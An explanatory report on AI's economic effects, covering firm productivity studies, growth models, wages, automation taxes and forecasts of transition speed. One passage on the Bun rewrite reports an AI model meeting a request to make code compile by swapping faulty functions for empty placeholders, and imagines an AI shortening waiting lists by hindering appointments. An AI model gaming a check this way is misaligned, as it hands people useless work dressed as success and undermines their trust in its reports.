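AI explains only part of the doubling. He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output by about 46 percent, based on comparing developers with their own past and with coworkers in the same month. Two stricter methods gave gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The size of the effect is hard to determine because developers chose when to start using AI and few still worked without it by the end, leaving a small comparison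 group.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target. A larger share of pull requests also added features or fixed faults. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The gain was concentrated in newer code. In code repositories that the firm had started since 2022, a developer's output rose by about 44 percent after the developer adopted AI. In older ones it rose by about 12 percent, which was not clearly different from zero. Old code may be harder for AI to work with, much as old factories were harder to fit with AI.

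Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company's number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to check. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also commented less and more often approved changes without commenting at all. Developers didn't reverse changes more often than before, but that is a crude measure of quality, and problems in code can take years to appear.

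Monthly spending on the main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. The study doesn't show whether customers got a better product or the company earned more.

### How large task gains become small firm gains

Much of the difference between task studies and firm studies arises because employees use AI for only a small part of the week. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, American employees used it for about 1.8 hours a week. If they worked 14 percent faster during those hours, as the customer-support agents did, they would save about 15 minutes, or 0.6 percent of a 40-hour week. If they worked 50 percent faster, they would save 54 minutes, or about 2.3 percent. These numbers are close to what American executives report. If employees used AI for ten hours a week and worked 50 percent faster during those hours, they would save 12.5 percent, so firms could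 gain far more by using AI for more of their work than by using a better tool for the same few tasks.

A firm also has to turn saved time into lower costs or more output it can sell. When support agents answer questions faster, customers don't ask more questions, so the firm gains only if it employs fewer agents, gives them other useful work or attracts more customers through better service. Most executives report no change in employment, so in many firms the saved minutes may have gone into slightly better work or a slightly easier day, neither of which quickly raises revenue per employee.

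Extra work in other tasks can also offset the gain. At the software company, developers wrote code faster, which created more code to review. Without automatic review, the extra code might have waited in a queue, and a study of coding speed alone would not have shown the delay.

Experiments that randomly assign an AI tool provide strong evidence about the task they test, but they usually stop measuring when the task is finished. They leave out the tasks for which AI is useless, the months of learning and reorganising, and what happens to the time saved.

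Studies of firms include all of that, but the firms decide for themselves whether to adopt AI. These studies also can't detect small gains, because sales per employee change for many other reasons. For the deep users outside technology, Yu and colleagues' figures imply a confidence interval from about 7 percent lower revenue per employee to about 7 percent higher. That range is too wide to detect a gain of 1.8 percent, which is what executives' forecasts imply for 2026.

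## When do productivity and incomes rise across the economy, and whose?

Most firms report little gain from AI so far, but American productivity has been growing faster than it did in the 2010s. Workers' pay has not kept up. Both trends began before AI could have had much effect, although AI may now be adding to them.

### Where American productivity stands

US labour productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, according to Syverson's August report for the Economic Innovation Group. In the boom of 1995 to 2004 it grew by nearly 3 percent a year. Ten years of growth at 2.2 percent instead of 1.5 would leave GDP per person about 7 percent higher.

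The latest official figures are slightly better. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.4 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The headline figure of 4.9 percent shows how much output per hour would grow in a year if the quarter's rise of about 1.2 percent continued. The Bureau's first estimate of that figure, a month earlier, was 3.6 percent. Growth over several years is a better guide, and it has averaged 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019.

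Productivity growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since 1947. Recent growth is therefore a return to normal after an unusually slow decade, and it would have to speed up much more to match the computer boom.

### How much of the pickup is due to AI?

Syverson doubts that AI alone started the rise in productivity growth, because growth picked up in mid-2022, when AI investment was still small relative to the economy and ChatGPT did not yet exist. Americans had also started more businesses and changed jobs more often since the pandemic began, which may have moved workers to more productive firms. AI could still have begun to contribute later. American executives estimated that AI raised their firms' productivity by 0.6 percent in 2025, which would explain nearly all of that year's extra growth.

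If AI were responsible, productivity growth should have risen most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson compared the change in each sector's contribution to productivity growth between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025 with the share of its firms using AI. Contributions tended to rise more in sectors that use more AI, but the link is weak enough to be chance. Much of the weakness comes from retail, whose contribution rose a lot although few retailers use AI. Without retail, the link is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be chance. Syverson warns against relying on that result, because with so few sectors, leaving out an inconvenient one can produce almost any pattern.

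Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, give AI more credit. They calculate that making and using software accounted for half of US labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2024, and for half of the rise in that growth from 0.8 percent a year in 2012–2017 to 2 percent. They see this as a sign that AI is already raising measured productivity. But their software figures include payroll systems and mobile apps as well as AI, and most of the period came before firms could use language models, so the calculation doesn't show how much AI contributed.

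### Weak links

Even very large improvements in some tasks may raise total output only a little, because output is limited by weak links, the tasks that hold it back however cheap the others become. Michael Kremer called this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, gives computing as an example. An ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet average US income has kept growing by about 2 percent a year, as it has for 150 years.

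Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a model of the whole economy on this idea. Producing anything requires a fixed set of tasks. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is only 0.3, so doing more of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another.

In this model, automating a task saves nothing at first, because a firm switches as soon as the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than a person. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Ten years after the switch, using the machine therefore costs about 30 percent less than having a person do the task.

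They then calculated how much US business productivity would have grown if no more tasks had moved to machines after 1950 but existing machines had still improved as fast as they did. TFP actually grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, and at least 87 percent of that growth would have disappeared. The machines' tasks would have become so cheap that improving the machines further would hardly have mattered, and nearly all production costs would have come from work that people still did.

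This estimate relies on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic. Nobody has records of which tasks American firms had automated in each decade, so they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in an industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By this method, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If tasks actually moved to machines half as fast, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the provable loss from stopping automation falls below 0.05 points of growth a year. The estimated loss also depends on σ, and is 57 percent of TFP growth if σ is 0.1.

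### What free cognitive work would add

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. If work that someone could do remotely with a computer makes up half of all pay, it is about a third of GDP. The table shows how much GDP would rise.

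| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work (one third of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Unlimited free cognitive work would raise GDP by only 19 percent with the value of σ that Jones and Tonetti prefer. But the formula keeps the output of all other tasks constant, so in it the people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and produced as much there as they used to earn, the output of those tasks would rise by half and GDP by about 78 percent.

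How soon the gains arrive depends on how fast workers change jobs. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7 percent of workers in automated routine jobs left them each year. At that rate, about a quarter of displaced workers would have changed jobs after ten years, and GDP would be about 33 percent higher. Even with perfect AI, more than half of the possible gain would still be missing after a decade.

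### A slow path and a fast one

AI won't become unlimited all at once, so Jones and Tonetti also simulated a gradual path. In the simulation, automation makes the economy richer, part of the extra output pays for research, and research improves machines, which leads to more automation. In one run, machines improve at the rate they have across all private business. In the other, all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

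On the first path, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than with steady 2 percent growth. On the second, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is a sign that the equations have stopped describing a real economy, but it shows how strong the feedback in the model is. In a May update, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) raised the first path's income gain to about 15 percent and the second path's growth in 2040 to 13 percent.

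One number, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ, measures how strongly automation feeds on itself. It is roughly

Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.43x)/3

where x is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is people's own yearly improvement and 3 is the economy's initial growth rate. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate, and if it is above 1, growth explodes. The first path has an x of 1.7 and a Φ of about 1. The second has an x of 4 and a Φ of about 2. The past is therefore very close to the boundary, and a moderate rise in the speed of automation would eventually make an enormous difference.

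On the first path, however, it would make no visible difference for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3 percent of tasks to people. Current data look much more like the first path than the second. The second path begins at 4.2 percent growth, while US labour productivity grew by 2.4 percent over the past year.

Critics doubt that the past is a good guide here. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on Bayesian Investor's personal blog, points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could affect them much. It adds that a low σ slows growth only as long as people do the remaining tasks. The two sides disagree mostly about when machines will be able to do physical work, which data on past automation can't settle.

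### Why ten-year forecasts differ so much

Forecasts for the next decade range even more widely. Bontadini and colleagues report forecasts of extra labour productivity growth from 0.12 percentage points a year, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, to 3.5 points, by the consultancy McKinsey. Acemoglu's 2024 forecast for extra TFP growth is below 0.1 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the numbers he chose and got 0.7 points.

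Many of these forecasts multiply the share of tasks that AI could help with, the share of those that firms will find it profitable to automate, and the saving on each one, then divide by the number of years. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used roughly 30 percent, 20 percent, 30 percent and ten years, which gives 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 10, or 0.18 percentage points a year. The table changes one of their numbers at a time.

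| Change to the calculation | Extra growth per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.18 |
| AI could help with 20% of tasks | 0.12 |
| AI could help with 35% of tasks | 0.21 |
| Each automated task costs 60% less | 0.36 |
| Firms automate the same tasks in 5 years | 0.36 |
| Firms automate 60% of the suitable tasks | 0.54 |
| Firms automate all the suitable tasks | 0.90 |

Acemoglu uses 20 percent for the share of tasks AI could help with, and the OECD economists use an average of 35 percent. Using the higher figure less than doubles the forecast. The adoption share could change the forecast far more, since it could rise fivefold. The speed of adoption also matters, because a task that a firm automates in year 12 adds nothing to a ten-year forecast.

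Low adoption is also the assumption that recent evidence has weakened most. The OECD numbers imply that firms will use AI profitably in 6 percent of all tasks after ten years (0.3 × 0.2). American employees already used AI for about 1.8 hours a week in late 2025, or 4.5 percent of a 40-hour week. An hour of AI use doesn't necessarily cut the cost of that hour's work by 30 percent, and many of those hours may not have benefited employers at all. Still, a forecast in which use barely grows looks too cautious.

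Even if AI could help with every task in the economy and firms automated all of them within ten years, a 30 percent saving would add only 3 points a year under the formula. The highest forecast, 3.5 points, therefore requires larger savings, or gains that the formula leaves out, such as new products and faster research.

Bontadini and colleagues try to include some of those gains. They treat AI as a tool for producing software, designs, research and other lasting knowledge, which firms then use to make everything else. Producing such knowledge already accounts for 10 to 15 percent of GDP, whereas the British steam-engine industry took about a century to reach 4 percent. Because AI improves an industry that is already large, they expect it to raise growth sooner than steam did. They estimate that it could add up to 1 percentage point a year to growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.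 These estimates depend on AI speeding up design, marketing and research as much as it has software development, and few studies have measured its effects on that other work.

### Who has earned more so far

The first income from a new technology goes to the people who build it. Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on a data centre in Ohio, including $6 billion on servers made abroad. American GDP rises by $4 billion, which becomes pay and profit for builders, electricians and equipment suppliers. The other $6 billion is income for foreign manufacturers, though some of it returns to American companies that designed the chips. If Ohio's electricians were already busy, the data centre also delays houses and factories they would have worked on. The company's customers gain only later, when they use the servers to produce something. By 2025, AI infrastructure spending was large enough to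 show up clearly in national investment figures, so part of recent economic growth comes from building AI rather than using it.

Workers as a group have gained little from the recent rise in productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour rose 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Hourly pay rose 4.2 percent, but consumer prices rose about 3.5 percent, so pay rose only 0.7 percent after inflation. Because output per hour also rose, labour costs per unit of output rose only 1.8 percent. Profits per unit of output at corporations outside finance rose 18.7 percent. Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

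One would expect the labour share to fall if AI were replacing workers, but a fall doesn't show that AI is the cause. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of private business income rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, when few firms had done much with generative AI. Inflation and the business cycle also affect any single year's figures.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Syverson concludes that AI had "remarkably little employment effect" in its first years. One study he cites, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, combined surveys of Danish workers with official records and found almost no change in pay or hours. But Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen behind in the occupations most exposed to AI. Studies of junior staff inside firms, such as Hosseini and Lichtinger's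 and the one using Ramp data, also disagree.

These results can all be true at once. Suppose people under 26 hold 8 percent of the jobs in an occupation and AI reduces their number by 15 percent. Total employment in the occupation falls by only 1.2 percent, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in most studies, though a beginner looking for a job would notice the change immediately. Another explanation for job losses among young workers is the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, because software companies hire many young people and cut back when borrowing gets expensive.

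### What decides whether wages catch up

Whether AI raises or lowers a person's pay depends on how much of the job it takes over. Jones contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers. A radiologist does many tasks besides reading scans, so when AI reads the scans, the remaining tasks become more valuable. Radiologists are now more numerous and better paid than they were in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. A self-driving car takes over nearly everything an Uber driver does, so it lowers drivers' pay.

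Althoff and Reichardt (2026) simulated these effects for the whole US labour market in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. They estimated people's skills, jobs and wages from a survey that has followed Americans since 1979, and had language models rate how AI would affect each task. In their model, AI can automate a task, make people faster at it, or simplify it so it needs less skill. Simplification is the new element. For example, if AI drafts good letters, a person who writes poorly can do an insurance claims job that used to require a good writer.

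In the moderate of three scenarios, average wages rise by 28 percent, and the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to wages at the 10th falls by 24 percent. Automation and faster work produce most of the rise in average wages, while simplification produces most of the narrowing in the wage gap. Verbal skills lose the most value, and manual and mathematical skills hold their value better. Office jobs such as financial clerk decline, while construction and manufacturing become more important. Relative pay often falls in the fastest-growing jobs because more people can do them.

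The average wage gain falls from 28 percent to 0.3 percent when Althoff and Reichardt account for AI being harder for some people to use than for others, though the wage ratio still falls by 15 percent. They estimated this difficulty from current use, which is lower among less skilled workers. The smaller gain may describe an early stage and the larger one a late stage. The estimates come from the first years of a new tool, and adoption should get easier as AI becomes simpler to use and employers train their staff. The model also assumes that competition makes employers pay each worker exactly what he or she adds to output, so it can't show employers keeping the gains as higher profits.

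The best-known historical example suggests that the early stage can last a long time. The economic historian Robert Allen calls the first decades of Britain's industrial revolution "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. By Allen's estimates, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12 percent. Profits grew instead, and factory owners reinvested much of them. Once they had built enough factories and machines to employ most workers productively, wages began to catch up. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

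Other historians, using different price data, find that wages rose sooner. Britain at the time also had few unions, a fast-growing population and no unemployment insurance. But if Allen is roughly right, people who started work in 1790 missed most of the gains that their grandchildren received.

### Would a slower transition be better?

The usual argument for slowing a transition is that it can harm the people who live through it, even if it eventually makes everyone better off. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) calculates how much slowing would be justified, based on Americans who did routine jobs, such as data entry and welding, in the 1980s. Their incomes fell by 12 percent between 1985 and 2000 as machines took over this work, and in the model they take until 2025 to recover. If only 2.7 percent leave for other work each year, half are still in the same kind of job after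 about 26 years.

Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best policy would have been a tax of 7.5 to 10 percent on automation equipment from 1985 to 1995, falling to about 1 percent by 2020. It would have turned the affected workers' losses of 1 to 3 percent of lifetime welfare into gains of up to 1 percent. The tax should be temporary because it helps only people still stuck in the old jobs, and there are fewer of them each year.

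A tax on machines raises the pay of workers who compete with them, because those workers can't earn more for a task than the machine costs. Suppose a machine enters a form for $1, so a clerk also gets $1 per form. A 10 percent tax raises both the machine's price and the clerk's pay to $1.10. The government collects 10 cents on each form a machine enters and can return the money to households. The country loses only on the few forms that firms shift to clerks even though a machine would be slightly cheaper without the tax.

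Slower technological progress has a similar effect on the clerk but costs much more. If the machine were worse and cost $1.10 per form to run, the clerk would still earn $1.10. But every form the machines entered would use up 10 cents more of real resources, and nobody would collect the extra 10 cents. Lehr and Restrepo therefore find no gain from slowing technological progress itself, even when the government doesn't tax automation.

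How much to slow the transition depends mainly on how fast people can change jobs. Lehr and Restrepo also studied Colombia, which cut its tariffs by more than a third within two years of 1990. That speed would have been right only if about 20 percent of the workers in formerly protected industries had moved each year, but about 3 percent did. Policies that help people change jobs, such as retraining, therefore make a faster transition less harmful.

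Beraja and Zorzi argue that the government should slow automation even if it doesn't care about inequality. In their model, firms automate too quickly because they weigh the present against the future differently from the workers they displace. Slowing automation in the model raises welfare by 4 percent, and important gains remain even with generous social insurance.

People also lose income and other benefits when AI's gains are delayed. Suppose AI would gradually raise national income by 7 percent over ten years, as Syverson's figures for faster growth imply, and the country postpones the whole process by two years. The total loss over time is 14 percent of one year's income, or about $4,200 for someone who earns $30,000 a year. GDP doesn't capture all of these losses. The Conversable Economist post suggests that AI's contribution to medicine may matter more for people's well-being than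 its effect on growth, and patients can't get back the years they spend waiting for a treatment.

A year after proposing the tax, Lehr and Restrepo reached a different conclusion about AI in *The Price of Intelligence: How Should Socially-minded Firms Price and Deploy AI?* (2025). (Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council for the AI company Anthropic.) They considered a company with a monopoly on an AI that can do one of 525 jobs at half the cost of a worker. The company already charges more than the AI costs to run, which limits the AI's use and protects workers at the expense of customers. Adding a tax would mostly hurt those customers.

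Under the usual pricing rule, a company's profit margin, as a share of the price, equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly demand reacts to price. If an AI costs $50 to run and the elasticity is 4, the company earns the most by charging about $67. Lehr and Restrepo multiply the margin by a number that depends on what the company cares about. A company that cares partly about the public might use 0.5 and charge about $57, which makes AI available to more customers. One that cares mainly about stable jobs might use 1.5 and charge $80 while workers are still adjusting, then less later.

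The argument against a tax therefore depends on AI companies having considerable market power. Lehr and Restrepo acknowledge that when more suppliers compete, prices fall closer to cost and the concern for displaced workers matters more. Competition is already strong for some uses, where newcomers such as DeepSeek have undercut the leading companies. A temporary tax would be easier to justify for routine work that many cheap models can do than for work that only one or two companies' models can do.

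## Could the transition be much shorter this time?

Electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, largely because firms had to replace old equipment and find new ways of working. AI might take much less time, because people can use it on phones and computers they already own and it can do part of the reorganising itself. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much of the reorganising AI can do and how soon it could do nearly all of it.

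### First use and deep use

Americans took up generative AI faster than they took up computers or the internet. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found this in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* and its later updates by comparing their own surveys with older government ones.

| Technology | Starting point | Share of working-age US adults using it about three years later | What a new user needed |
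|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM's first PC, 1981 | about 20% | A machine costing more than $1,500 |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | about 30% | A computer and a connection |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | about 55% | A phone or computer with internet access |

AI's lead owes a lot to the last column. It spread quickly because computers and the internet had already spread slowly.

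Longer histories also show adoption speeding up. In 2010 Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries after their invention. The lag averaged 45 years and fell from more than a century for steamships to about 15 years for personal computers. Part of this fall may arise because the data end in 2003, so a technology invented in 1975 could enter the study only if countries adopted it within 28 years.

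Starting to use a technology is different from using it heavily. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they began to use new technologies, but had fallen further behind in how much they used them.

Generative AI already shows a similar gap. In slides for a World Bank conference, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted that 40 percent of US adults used it, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. He estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which is consistent with AI saving a quarter of those hours.

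In Bick and his colleagues' later surveys, the share of working hours spent using generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in November 2024 to 5.7 percent in August 2025. The share would reach half of all working hours in about 21 years if it kept rising by the same number of points each year, or in about five if it kept growing by the same percentage. Both paths fit the two surveys equally well.

### What two software rewrites cost

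Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust, which catches many memory errors before a program runs. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He did it in 11 days for about $165,000 at list prices, using up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at once. That is less than a quarter of what the three engineers would have cost, assuming $250,000 a year each. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a model that wasn't yet on sale, so this was a favourable case.

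GitHub did something similar with the program that runs its Copilot coding agents. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust took about 14.5 weeks and roughly $120,000 in AI charges. Jovanović notes that colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other software, although GitHub advertised it as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Toub, who led the project, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. The team kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

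A faster rewrite leaves less time for new work to pile up, a benefit that the price of labour doesn't capture. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how ordinary rewrites overrun. A team plans nine months, but its colleagues keep adding features to the old program, which creates another six months of work. During those six months they add more features. If each round is two thirds as long as the one before, the rewrite takes 27 months. A team that finishes the first round in 11 days has less than a day of catching up to do.

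Cheaper rewrites can also change whether a firm reorganises at all. The earlier firm could earn 40 more a year by reorganising but never did, because it would have cost 500, or 50 a year. If 200 of the 500 was for new software and AI cuts that part by 90 percent, reorganising costs 320, or 32 a year, and the firm goes ahead. If only 100 was for software, the same cut lowers the total to 410, or 41 a year, and the firm still doesn't reorganise.

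Both rewrites were easier than most reorganisations because the engineers knew exactly what the result should do. Bun had automatic tests with over a million checks, which worked in either language. Sumner also told the AI to copy the old program's structure, so nobody had to invent a new design. An insurer that wants a better way of handling claims has no comparable tests to check whether it has found one. The rewrites are therefore better evidence about replacing old software than about discovering new ways to work.

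Checking also took longer than writing. Eight weeks after Sumner merged the new code, Bun's Rust version was still only a test release, although Anthropic's own coding tool had been using it for three weeks. By then the team had completed 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 known faults the rewrite had introduced. Most of the faults came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

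### Firms that start from scratch

A new firm has no old software or habits to replace. Chatterji and colleagues, one of whom also works at OpenAI, describe a firm as a network of steps that turn inputs into output. The more steps an established firm has built on one another, the more it costs to change them, while a new competitor can design a shorter sequence around AI from the beginning. They also suggest that AI agents could build up their own knowledge of how to coordinate work, which would shorten the many years firms usually need to accumulate intangible capital.

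These are theoretical possibilities, and new firms still have to grow. If firms designed around AI start with 1 percent of an industry's sales, they need almost ten years to reach 50 percent if their share grows by half each year, or between five and six if it doubles each year. Growth like that is more plausible in software or advertising than in banking or hospitals, where a newcomer needs licences, buildings and customers' trust. Established firms may also reorganise once newcomers take some of their business, so the industry could change well before the newcomers dominate it.

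### If AI does the reorganising

Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, ask economists to take seriously the prospect that AI could match or exceed people in virtually all cognitive work within a decade. The conference papers they introduce start by assuming that such AI exists.

Even then, they expect a delay, because firms have designed most of their procedures so that nobody has to solve an unusual problem. A bank may refuse every loan application that doesn't fit its form, so an AI that could assess the unusual ones is no use until the bank changes the procedure. Managers are slow to make such changes, which leaves the AI underused in the short run, but they do make them in the long run. The introduction also summarises work by the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the weak-links model), who argues that physical experiments,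 regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence.

The length of the short run depends on how much of the redesign AI does. Suppose an insurer needs six months to design a new way of handling claims, a year to build the software, and six months to train its staff and test the result. If AI builds the software ten times faster, the two-year project takes about 13 months. If AI also does the design work ten times faster, the project takes about eight months, six of them for training and testing. If AI handles the claims as well, there are few staff left to train. The dip in the productivity J-curve would then be smaller too, because the firm would take fewer people away from production.

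An AI that could do all this would have to be far better at open-ended work than today's systems. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think it may arrive soon. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development. On 10 November they forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human research team without AI. They also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group member who expected the fastest progress, had previously given a superhuman researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

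The main reason for the change was a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR combined many tests into one score. The best score had been rising by about 15 points a year, but since October 2025 it has risen by about 29 a year, 1.9 times as fast (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80 percent of the extra speed came from AI. That is about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Lifland and his colleagues use this figure. Under even the most aggressive version of their own model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4 percent chance.

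This evidence has several weak points. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests are. The 80 percent is a guess, and METR removed from the public version the evidence for its view that growth in computing power doesn't explain the speed-up. The forecasters' several methods mostly point to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but many extrapolate from data about the same company, so an error in those data would affect them together.

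The group's record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable goals had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they raised to about 75 percent in July. Their forecasts also change a lot. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a laboratory would rather keep than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. Even someone who trusts the method should expect the dates to shift again, possibly in the other direction.

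### Why it could still be slow

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a slow transition in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI will spread through people and institutions as electricity and the internet did. They count both as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

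Narayanan divides this process into four stages, each with its own kind of evidence. Test scores measure inventions, and experiments with users measure the products built on them. Surveys measure early adoption, and economic statistics measure whether people and firms have adapted. METR's report is about the first stage. Someone could accept its estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up and still expect adaptation to take decades.

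Part of the argument concerns which tasks AI can do. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. When Kapoor and his colleagues had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The models they tested date from the summer or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since, so they plan to repeat the test regularly. The gap also affects how to interpret METR's score, because most of the tests in it have clear goals and results that a computer can check.

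Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes Narayanan as saying that AI will do any task that someone can specify precisely. Narayanan expects people to keep the work between those tasks, such as deciding what to do next, even if AI becomes able to do it, because they will be reluctant to leave it to a machine when nobody knows what could go wrong. This is a forecast about people's choices, and competition could prove it wrong. If a firm that lets AI decide what to do next earns more than its rivals and rarely suffers for it, the rivals will be under pressure to do the same. The work between the tasks might also take up only a few hours of the current working week.

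Bun's rewrite is a good example of this kind of work. Before the AI wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with it how to translate Zig into Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. When he asked for all the parts to compile, meaning the computer could translate them without errors, the AI replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders, which met the request but made the program useless. To stop this, he had to change the AI reviewers' instructions. Sumner had built the original program and could recognise a bad shortcut, but a hospital manager who asks an AI to shorten waiting lists may not notice that it has done so by making appointments harder to request.

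People may also refuse to rely on AI that performs well. Kapoor and his colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they regard as safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They add that AI may speed up the search for new drugs, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. They want to find out which of these limits societies could safely loosen. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi extend the argument to organisations, holding that even AI with general human abilities would not lead to a bureaucracy without people.

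Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that his framework holds unless there is a break with the past, for example through AI that improves itself. But he sees no laboratory achievement that would suddenly put everyone out of work, because the later stages still have to follow. That exception makes the framework hard to refute, since slow spread would fit it and very fast spread would count as a break. It becomes testable only once its supporters say what they expect by a particular date.

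### What each side expects by the end of 2029

Many events cited as proof for one side are consistent with both. Kapoor and his colleagues also expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, so higher test scores aren't evidence for a short transition. More users and more rewrites like Bun's wouldn't settle the question either. The table lists developments on which the two sides differ. Only some, such as the dates for AI researchers and the growth figure of 2.5 percent, come directly from published forecasts, and the others follow from each side's argument.

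| What to watch | If the transition is short | If the transition is long |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | From 2027 or soon after, a leading laboratory can do without human researchers | People still choose the questions and judge the results |
| Redesigning work outside software | Established firms finish large redesigns in months, with AI doing most of the planning | Large redesigns still take years |
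| Office jobs | Employment falls across most office occupations | Many jobs change a great deal, but total office employment doesn't collapse |
| Firms designed around AI | They take a large share of sales in several industries | They grow, but mainly in software and other lightly regulated work |
| US economic growth | Well above 3 percent a year by 2029 | About 2.5 percent a year |

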